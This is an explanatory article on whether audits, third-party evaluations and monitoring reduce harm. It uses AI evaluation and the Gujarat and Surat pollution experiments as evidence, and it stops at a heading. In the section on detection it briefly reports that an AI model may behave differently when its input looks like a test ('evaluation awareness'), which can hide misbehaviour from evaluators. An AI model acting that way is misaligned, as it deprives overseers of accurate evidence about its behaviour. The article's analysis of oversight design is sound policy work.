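# Do audits and monitoring make AI safer? Evidence from AI and other regulated fields

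## How checking is supposed to reduce harm

Auditing means examining an organisation or product against stated criteria and reporting the result. Governments and companies have long relied on it in finance, food safety, aviation and pollution control, and increasingly rely on it for AI. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, let outsiders test their models or review their safety claims.

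The usual argument for outside checks is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer decides when its own model is safe enough to release, and it also earns money by releasing early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this puts pressure on a company's own safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off too soon. An outsider has less reason to give in to that pressure. Most of the experiments on whether outside checks make anyone safer come from older fields such as factories, workplaces, hospitals and public services.

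### Kinds of checking

An audit is a structured check of an organisation or system against stated criteria, ending in a report. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy. In Illinois, for example, annual independent compliance audits begin in 2028, according to *United States* (2026), a survey of the new American rules on frontier AI by the lawyer Tam.

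Auditors differ in how independent they are of the company, plant, employer or agency they examine. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe the conventional division. A company carries out a first-party audit on its own product, a customer or the customer's contractor carries out a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body carries out a third-party audit. But a third-party audit may work just like a first-party one if the company picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

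Third-party evaluation is testing of an AI system by people outside the company that built it, with or without a standard to pass. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, evaluated the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluation covered the models' capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and the companies' monitoring of them. It produced a judgement about risk, not a pass or fail result.

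Verification is narrower and means checking whether a developer's specific claim is true. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. A verifier therefore has to report both whether a claim is true and how well the developer's evidence supports it.

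A monitoring-only intervention adds observation or reporting but no new penalty, reward or price for what the observer finds. New York's hiring law, Local Law 144, is close to a pure example. Employers must commission a bias audit of their automated hiring tools and publish the results, but they may keep using a tool even if the audit shows it is biased. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) calls this a faulty "theory of change", or account of how the audit would lead to fairer hiring.

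### The chain from fault to harm

For any of these checks to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order.

1. Detection: the checker finds the fault.
2. Reporting: the checker reports it truthfully.
3. Action: someone with power over the audited party reads the report and acts on it.
4. Change: the audited party changes what it does.
5. Harm reduction: the change makes the harm smaller.

If any link fails, the earlier ones don't reduce harm. If each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Strengthening one link also helps only as far as the others hold. Raji and colleagues raise this point when they suggest that giving auditors access may matter only if the auditors are independent.

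The simplest reason a check misses a problem is that the checker cannot see enough. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of HireVue, a seller of automated job interviews, in which the auditor reviewed the documents for a single assessment and never independently tested the company's data or models. Advance warning also makes problems harder to detect. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals where patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. An AI model may itself behave differently when its input looks like a test. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such "evaluation awareness" might have weakened the company's alignment tests, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

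Sometimes there is nothing definite to check. *From Claim to Check*, a study of 61 public claims by 12 AI model creators, rates only 21% as directly verifiable from the material released with them. Many of the others fail because their wording is vague or the test method is not fully described. Even when rules are clear, inspectors can disagree about how to apply them. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code.

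Auditing can fail at the reporting step when an honest report costs the auditor money. Car owners tend not to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car, so stations have a reason to pass cars. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. In a randomized trial, pollution auditors reported more accurately once a central fund paid them. Raji and colleagues argue from this evidence that audited parties should not choose or pay their own auditors.

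Someone must then act on the findings, which secrecy can prevent. HireVue, for example, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. Even a public report may reach only people who lack the authority to act on it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a statement of purpose by an organisation that tests AI models for deception, concedes that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to ensure they improve safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, made the same complaint about the outside testing that frontier developers now welcome. Bogen said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

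An audit may not lead to change, even when everyone has read the report. Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users when delivering job and housing advertisements, but repeat audits showed that the discrimination continued. Without those repeat audits, the first audit would have looked like a success because Facebook had promised to change.

Finally, the audited party may change something without reducing the harm. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) give the example of American rules that made manufacturers publish their releases of listed toxic chemicals. Reported releases fell, but some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic, and others changed only how they estimated releases. Fung and colleagues judge the policy useful on balance, though the fall in reported releases overstates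 its effect.

### The deterrence condition

Whether the audited party changes depends partly on what it would cost to carry on as before. Economists write this as a comparison of two costs. A party that cares only about its average gain or loss complies when

p × q × F ≥ c

where p is the chance that a checker detects the fault, q is the chance that someone acts on the finding, F is the cost then imposed on the party, and c is the cost of complying. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, gave it its modern form. Becker used a single probability, the share of offences that end in a conviction, which already combines detection with action. For audits it helps to keep the two apart, because one group of people usually does the detecting and another decides on the consequence. A reform can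 easily improve the first and leave the second alone.

Take a company that would have to spend 10 to comply and would lose 100 if someone acted on a bad finding.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of action (q) | Expected cost of not complying | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 36 | Yes |

Raising detection from 0.2 to 0.9 is an enormous improvement in auditing. When only one finding in ten leads to action, the improvement changes nothing, since an expected loss of 9 is still cheaper than spending 10. Even certain detection would bring the company only to the break-even point. When four findings in ten lead to action, the same improvement takes the expected loss from 8 to 36 and the company complies. (It would already comply at a detection rate of 0.25.)

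Real companies face different compliance costs. Even if q stayed at 0.1 for all of them, better detection would still lead companies whose costs lie between 2 and 9 to comply. The average improvement would be modest and would come entirely from cheap repairs, leaving the expensive faults in place.

A larger penalty can make up for weak detection, up to a limit. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, gives the standard rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of imposing it. If a violation does 50 in harm and the combined chance of detection (p) and action (q) is 0.08, the fine has to be 625. But nobody can pay more than they own, so for very large harms p and q have to be higher.

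Mistaken findings also weaken deterrence. Clearing a guilty party lowers the expected cost of violating, and penalising an innocent one raises the expected cost of complying, so both errors reduce the incentive to comply. If a is the chance that an examined party is cleared when guilty, and b the chance that it is found at fault when innocent, the incentive to comply, on Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, is p × (1 − a − b) × F. Suppose an authority examines one company in five, always imposes the cost of 100 after a finding of fault, and makes no errors. The incentive is then 20, twice the compliance cost of 10. Wrongful clearances at a rate of 0.3 would cut it to 14, and wrongful findings at a rate of 0.25 would cut it to 15. Both together would cut it to 9, which is less than the compliance cost, so the company would stop complying.

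Monitoring alone does not change F, the penalty for a fault. It can still deter a fault that an existing law already penalises, because it raises p, the probability of detection. But if nothing penalises the fault, F is zero, so the expected penalty, p × F, is also zero however good the monitoring is.

### Other routes to change

The condition applies to a party that knows its faults and weighs the consequences of keeping them. Many parties don't know their faults, and checking can reduce harm by revealing them. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed without needing the threat of a fine. This works when a party wants to fix a fault once it learns of it, and probably works best for faults that are cheap to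 fix or embarrassing to leave. The example does not show how many of the problems the developers would have found themselves.

Engineers and managers may also take more care, out of professional pride, when they expect a competent stranger to look over their work. Apollo Research guesses that the mere existence of auditors might raise safety slightly, and auditors working under New York's hiring law told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the law had led some companies to adopt wider responsible-AI practices. This evidence is thin because it comes from people who do audits for a living.

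Customers can also punish a bad result, without any official action, by taking their business elsewhere. If that lost business counts as part of F, q depends on thousands of separate buyers noticing the result and caring about it. Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window since 1997, so diners see it while they can still walk away. Early research that Fung and colleagues cite found that A-graded restaurants gained revenue and C-graded ones lost it, that hygiene improved and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. Hospital report cards have had much less effect, because most patients ignore them and rely on their doctors and families. The restaurant evidence is also mixed. A later analysis of ten jurisdictions, which Raji and colleagues cite, found that grades were inflated and inconsistent and that inspectors spent time on grading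 at the expense of more serious hazards.

### Measuring whether harm fell

A process measure counts checking activity or paperwork, such as inspections made or standards documented. An outcome measure tracks the harm that the checking is meant to reduce, such as pollution, injuries or unsafe model behaviour. A process measure can improve greatly with little change in the outcome measure. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen set of industrial plants, but the plants' compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

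Comparing audited organisations with unaudited ones, without an experiment, can mislead because the two groups usually differed before any audit. Careful companies may be the ones that volunteer for audits, which makes audits look effective even if they do nothing. The bias is the opposite when a regulator chooses whom to inspect. In the Indian case, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate, from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, yet a simple comparison would make inspections appear to cause pollution. Auditors also find faults that nobody would have recorded otherwise, so a fair comparison needs the same independent measurement in both groups.

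Random assignment makes the audited and unaudited plants similar at the start. Researchers draw lots to decide which plants receive the audit, and the rest form the control group, which shows what would have happened without it. Because the draw is random, both groups should have roughly equal shares of cleaner and dirtier plants and of keen and reluctant managers, and they should also be similar in ways nobody recorded. A later difference between the groups reflects either the audit or chance.

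The standard error measures how much luck is likely to shift an estimate. In a hypothetical trial with 100 plants in each group, audited plants average 40 units of pollution and control plants average 46, so the estimated effect is a fall of 6 units. If individual plants typically vary by about 14 units around their group's average, the standard error is about 2, so repeating the random assignment would typically shift the estimate by about 2 units in either direction.

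A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so here it runs from a fall of 9.9 to a fall of 2.1. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. With only 25 plants in each group, the standard error would double to about 4, and the interval would run from a fall of 13.8 to a rise of 1.8. That result would be equally consistent with an audit that does nothing and one that removes a quarter of the pollution.

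## When the factory no longer chooses its auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit. The state's High Court ordered the audits after farmers sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010 four economists and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, tried a different arrangement on about half the eligible plants in two cities. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured both whether the auditors became more truthful and whether the plants became cleaner, which few studies of auditing do.

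### The old market for audits

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off a firm that filed false reports.

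But the plant still chose the auditor, so a firm with a reputation for strictness could expect to lose customers to a lenient one. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that admitted paying anything paid about 24,000 on average. Most of the plants were textile plants, where three proper visits with laboratory tests cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

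### The design

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. By lot, 233 plants entered the new system for two years and 240 stayed in the old one. Four things changed for the treated plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
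- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are independent repeat measurements, on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the audit. Everyone knew the odds, but nobody had warning of a particular visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

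To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant. They divided it by the usual spread of back-check readings to put the pollutants on one scale, then averaged the results.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants without telling the auditors, which let the researchers compare the two systems. The back-check results did not go to the board or affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups.

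### What the auditors reported

The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
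|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-check readings didn't bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had been aiming just under the limit to save money on cleaning, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. The back-checks also produced more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor gains nothing by making a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors had probably not measured at all and wrote down a number that would pass.

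Across all pollutants, back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits at control plants, while auditors reported about 85%. The 29-percentage-point difference is the false-compliance rate, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit when an independent measurement found they were not. Strictly, this is a minimum, because any compliant readings that auditors reported as over the limit would offset some of the false passes. These figures imply that auditors passed about two thirds of the readings that were over the limit, and that about a third of the passes they reported were false.

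The new system cut the false-compliance rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, leaving it at roughly 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the cut runs from about 16 to 31 points, so the cut is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some bunching remained, as the table shows.

Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so part of the gap between audits and back-checks might reflect a real but temporary improvement. This part is probably small, because the treated plants had the same notice and their gap was only about 5 points.

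Another possibility is that the new system attracted more honest or more skilled auditors. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). They added auditor fixed effects, a statistical adjustment that compares each firm's reports on treated plants with its own reports on control plants. With the adjustment, a reading from a treated plant was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, compared with 15 points without it. The same firms reported violations more often when a central pool paid them than when the plant did.

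This result also makes it unlikely that the higher fee worked simply by making audit firms richer, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work at all its plants. It rules out the explanation that auditors behaved better merely because they knew they were in a study. The evidence is weaker on the strictest measure, the gap between each audit reading and its back-check. The within-firm estimate on that measure has the expected sign and a similar size, but it rests on many fewer readings and could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

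### What the plants did

Average pollution at the treated plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control plants (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water uses up, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste received no further treatment elsewhere. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that pollutant would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

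Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The estimate for air was 0.05 and could easily be zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, without separating the two.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Average pollution still fell because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were so far over the limit that they could cut a lot and still break the law. The estimated effect was close to zero over the cleaner three quarters of the range of readings and more than half a standard deviation at the 95th percentile, though the estimates for single points in the range are imprecise.

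The average also depends on a few very high readings at control plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. They argue that the high readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average. That is a good reason to keep the readings, but the size of the effect is still much less certain than the improvement in the auditors' honesty.

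The board's penalties explain why it was the dirtiest plants that responded. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit could usually expect a letter or a citation. For readings more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases. The threats were credible, since about one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the trial. In terms of the deterrence condition, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection, for every plant over the limit, but q × F, the chance of action times its cost, was large only for the worst offenders.

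The new system also did little about plants that avoided auditing. About three in ten plants in each group filed no report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that some of the dirtiest plants in the control group were among them. They estimate that the reform's gross cost was about $1,300 per plant and its benefits about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The cost of cleaning up, for example, includes only equipment.

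### Which change did the work?

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant received all of them, with the accuracy pay added in the second year. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few plants per group to detect much.

Each change probably depended on the others. If auditors are paid more but nobody re-measures their work, they can pocket the extra money or share it with the plant. With back-checks alone, the plant can still rehire whichever auditor is most lenient. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

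Some indirect evidence suggests what individual parts of the reform did. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began at the start of 2010. Reported pollution at control plants did not jump. Since the researchers did not randomize the timing, something else that changed for treated plants at that point could be responsible. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also mattered by themselves. Late in the trial, auditors reported more accurately at control plants if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised that control plants were no longer exempt.

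Italy provides better evidence on the effect of assignment alone. In 2011 it began replacing municipal auditors chosen by the mayor with randomly assigned ones, and towns switched at different times. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared towns before and after their switch with towns that had yet to switch. Budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, with larger gains where the mayor was most likely to have had influence over the auditor and where the auditors had more expertise. This suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party can help even without the other Gujarat reforms, although the Italian reform was not a randomized trial and town accounts differ from factory waste.

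### What Gujarat kept

The board approved three of the changes in 2012: random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks by academic experts. The High Court had created the scheme and had to agree to any revision, so the new rules took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials have any say in who audits whom.

The board did not introduce the back-checks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organisation that helped fund the trial, board officials were still reading the audit reports themselves in 2019 instead of sending anyone to re-measure. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the others for later. By the researchers' own reasoning, this is a serious gap, because a plant that can no longer choose its auditor can still offer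 a bribe, and an auditor who accepts it runs little risk of being contradicted by a second measurement.

The reform covered the whole state at once, which left no control group for a later study. The best evidence on how it has worked is *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). CAG examined audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019 and found that the air readings in them did not match those from the board's own inspections or the continuous monitors on chimneys. The chapter does not report how large the mismatches were or whether they favoured the plants. CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", though mainly because few reports calculated a plant's total emissions and none of the reports were public. The state had also cut the board's approved posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, which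 makes back-checks and enforcement harder.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat model but changed nothing, and as of 2019 their rules only required plants to certify their own compliance. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now call for random assignment of environmental auditors across India. However, they leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, without explaining how this fits with random assignment.

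### Would it work for AI developers?

Frontier developers now mostly choose their own outside evaluators and either pay them or set the terms of their access, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). This resembles the old Gujarat system, although AI evaluators' reports are often public, and concern for their reputations may restrain them more than it did Gujarat's auditors. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with a few prominent auditors, but add that recent American history, including the failures of the credit-rating agencies, shows that reputation alone is not enough.

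Central payment is probably the easiest feature to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that someone else spends, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. The fee would have to cover the real cost of the work. In Gujarat, the researchers could estimate that cost from the board's charges for taking samples, and an AI fund would need a similar basis for its fee.

Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms doing much the same work. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the developers' own staff. A lottery would stop a developer from dismissing a strict auditor, but it would not remove friendships or hopes of a future job. An auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems, so assignments would probably have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for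 financial audits. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that private auditors appointed by a public body may get less access to evidence than the public body would, and that the appointments may cause delays.

Until such a system exists, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company. These measures are sensible, but Gujarat's experience is a reason not to expect too much from them. Under its old rules, auditors already had to be certified, could work for the same plant for no more than three years and could be struck off, yet they still let most violations pass.

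Back-checks are the feature least likely to carry over to AI unchanged. Two competent technicians who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers on average, but competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe to release. Paying them for agreement could reward conformity instead of accuracy. Back-checks would work better for narrow tests that a second team can rerun on the same version of the model. For broader judgements, a planted flaw could replace the second measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it.

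None of these changes would create an equivalent of the board's power to cut off a factory's electricity. If an honest bad report leads to no fine or blocked release, the developer is in much the same position as a plant just over the pollution limit, unless the publicity does it significant harm.

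## Pollution monitors with and without a price on pollution: the Surat experiments

The Gujarat reform made auditors more honest but left the board's penalties as they were. Two later trials with the same regulator, in the textile centre of Surat, help separate the value of better information from the value of acting on it. In the monitors trial, plants had to send the board live readings of their pollution, but no new penalty depended on the readings. In the market trial, plants had to pay for what they emitted. The earlier trial that doubled inspections across the state's industrial regions helps explain why more checking can achieve so little.

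### Live readings without a new penalty

A continuous emissions monitor in a factory chimney records particulate pollution minute by minute and costs the plant 200,000 to 300,000 rupees (about $2,800 to $4,200). *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a rule that made 373 large plants around Surat install monitors in stages. Eleven pilot plants went first, and a lottery set the deadlines for the rest. The researchers compared 141 plants with an early deadline to 139 with a late one. By the end, 97% of the early plants still in business were sending live data to the pollution board, compared with none of the late ones.

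The board could not use these readings to punish a plant, because only samples an inspector had taken by hand were legally valid. Instead, it drew up a weekly list of the five plants whose readings exceeded the limit by the most, and took stronger action the longer a plant stayed on the list.

| Weeks in a row among the five worst | The board's response | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic text message and email | March 2018 |
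| 2 | Email and letter | May 2018 |
| 3 | Meeting with the plant | July 2018 |
| 4 | Site visit and hand-taken sample | September 2018 |

If the hand-taken sample was over the limit, the board sent a formal notice and could then close the plant. The board followed a similar series of steps for plants whose monitors sent too little data.

The trial tested almost, but not entirely, monitoring alone, because a plant that stayed among the worst for a month became more likely to face an inspection that could lead to real penalties. But only five plants a week could be on the pollution list, and one better week restarted a plant's month. The site visits had also been running for only three to six months when the researchers last measured pollution.

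### Reading the null result

At the end of the trial, particulate pollution was 19.8 milligrams per cubic metre lower at the early plants than at the late plants, with a standard error of 28.8. This is a null result, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced the difference. The average across all plants was 185, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 41% to a rise of 20%. The result is consistent with the monitors having no effect, but also with their cutting pollution by a third.

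The researchers had expected to be able to detect a fall of 19.5%, assuming that readings would have a standard deviation of 85 milligrams. The actual standard deviation was 211, and only 240 plants supplied usable readings. They had also expected each plant's first reading to help predict its last, which would have removed some of the noise, but it predicted almost nothing. As a rule of thumb, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. For this trial, that effect is about 80 milligrams, or 44% of the average.

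An analysis in logarithms is more informative because it compares proportional changes, which gives a few extremely dirty plants less influence on the result. The early plants were about 5% dirtier (an estimate of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.10), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14% to a rise of 28%. Monitoring is therefore unlikely to have cut pollution at a typical plant by more than about 14%. Total pollution could still have fallen by more, because large cuts at a few of the dirtiest plants, the kind that had responded to honest auditors, would barely change the average of the logarithms.

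Trained observers also graded the darkness of each plant's smoke in nine rounds after the board began acting on the data, and found no difference between the groups. This is weaker evidence, because one extra point on their five-point scale was associated with only about 20% more particulate.

About 40% of the late plants, which served as the control group, had already installed a monitor, although none were sending data. If owning a monitor makes a plant more careful, the trial picked up only about 59% of that effect, because it compared a group in which 99% owned one with a group in which 40% did. With a correction for this, the largest plausible fall in pollution from owning a monitor rises from 14% to about 22%. The correction doesn't apply to the effect of letting the board see the data, because 97% of the treated plants were sending data and none of the late plants were.

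By June 2019, 21% of the early plants had gone out of business, compared with 12% of the late ones. If monitoring contributed to any of these closures, comparing only the surviving plants would miss that part of its effect.

Despite these weaknesses, the control group was valuable. Average readings across the two groups fell from 338 milligrams at the start of the study to 185 at the end. Without the control group, it would have been easy to mistakenly credit the monitors with cutting pollution nearly in half.

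A monitor's raw signal means little until someone calibrates it against hand-taken samples. In 2017 the board noticed suspiciously low readings from monitors whose calibration the plants had arranged themselves. Independent calibrations showed that true emissions were much higher. The same problem arises in audits when the audited party pays for the measurement. After the correction, the monitors tracked hand-taken samples closely, so bad data probably does not explain the null result.

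Two tests together make a large direct effect of the monitors on emissions unlikely, but they leave room for a modest one. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) therefore went further than the evidence allows when they later wrote, in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, that the devices have no direct effect. The second test, which Greenstone and colleagues report in the online appendix, uses 796 samples that the board's inspectors took at 197 plants. It estimates an effect of almost exactly zero, but the interval runs from a fall of 32% to a rise of 33%, or from a fall of 21% to a rise of 13% in the logarithmic version. The estimate also depends on when each plant actually installed its monitor, which the lottery only partly determined.

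### Adding a price

Greenstone and colleagues had suggested three explanations for the null result: too few plants, monitors in the control group, and unchanged penalty rules. The market trial bears on the third. In May 2019 a new lottery divided the Surat plants. After the board removed those that were closed or seasonal, 162 were in the new emissions market and 156 remained under the old rules. Every plant in both groups had to have a monitor.

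The market worked as follows.

1. The board set a cap on the total particulate that the 162 plants could emit. It began at 280 tons a month and came down in steps to 170.
2. It issued permits, each good for one kilogram. Plants received 80% of them free, in proportion to the capacity of their boilers and heaters, and the board offered the rest at auction.
3. Plants bought and sold permits among themselves, mainly in weekly auctions.
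4. After each period of four to six weeks, the board compared a plant's permits with its monitored emissions. A plant that was short paid 200 rupees for every missing kilogram, out of a deposit it had lodged beforehand.

Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees, so the fine of 200 rupees was at least twelve times the price of complying. The monitor brought p, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, close to 1. Even at the highest permit price, complying would be cheaper than risking the fine as long as the board collected more than 8% of the fines it was owed.

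The board showed early on that it would collect fines. Two plants were short of permits in the first period, and one paid its fine. The other was short by 3,260 kilograms and had never paid a deposit, so the board ordered it to close. The plant paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost, and reopened after two weeks.

Over the ten periods, plants held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, or 97% without the extra permits that the board gave to plants that had been idle after the Covid lockdown. Before the market opened, 66% of the same plants met the legal limit on the concentration of particulate in their smoke. These rates measure compliance with different rules, and a plant in the market can comply by buying permits without cutting its emissions, so the change in emissions is a better test.

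Greenstone and colleagues estimate that emissions fell by 20 to 30% relative to the control group, or 18 to 27% if the logarithms are converted exactly. The estimate is a range because the monitoring data have gaps. When a market plant's monitor stopped reporting, the board assumed high emissions for the missing time, up to a rate of about 8 kilograms an hour, more than twice what an average plant emitted. Control plants faced no such penalty for gaps, and they reported less data for much of the trial. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much plants emitted while their monitors weren't reporting.

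| Assumption about missing readings | Estimated change in emissions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out months with no readings | −18% | −29% to −4% |
| Use the plant's own average | −25% | −35% to −13% |
| Use the group's average for that month | −27% | −35% to −18% |
| Own average for control plants, own 90th-percentile reading for market plants | −10% | −23% to +4% |
| Own average for control plants, the board's punitive rate for market plants | +1% | −13% to +17% |

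The bottom two rows use deliberately harsh assumptions: that market plants polluted far more than usual whenever their monitors were off, while control plants polluted as normal. Market plants may have done this to some extent, because a plant already charged a punitive rate for an outage saves nothing by running its filters during it. But market plants had relatively few gaps in their monitoring, and a real fall in pollution of about a fifth is much more plausible than no fall.

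Both groups of plants had monitors, so comparing them separates the effect of monitoring from the effect of its consequences. If a device in the chimney makes managers more careful, it should do so in both groups, and that effect should drop out of the comparison. The remaining difference is the effect of what happened after the readings came in. Every kilogram recorded at a market plant had a price, while readings from control plants could at most help the board decide where to send an inspector.

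The market changed several things at once, though. Its fines followed a fixed formula, its limit applied to the total weight of pollution instead of the concentration on the day of a visit, and plants could trade permits. The cap also turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the board then tightened it further. The fall in emissions therefore came partly from stricter limits and partly from better enforcement, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

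The market could not have worked without monitors, since the board needed a running total of each plant's emissions to know how many permits the plant owed. No group in either trial faced a price without a monitor. The combined evidence suggests that the monitors were necessary but not sufficient for the improvement.

Nearly all the plants already owned some equipment for cleaning their smoke, and the market did not lead them to buy more, so they probably reduced emissions mostly by changing how they ran their plants, for example by using filters more often or replacing them sooner. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading cut the cost of achieving a given level of emissions by 11%, and that an expanded market's health benefits would be at least 25 times its costs.

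Since 2014, India's national pollution board has required monitors at large plants in 17 industries, a much larger program that also puts no price on pollution. The readings there cannot serve as legal grounds for a penalty either. A law that gave a regulator live access to an AI developer's safety tests, but no power to act on the results, would have the same gap.

### More inspections, chosen at random

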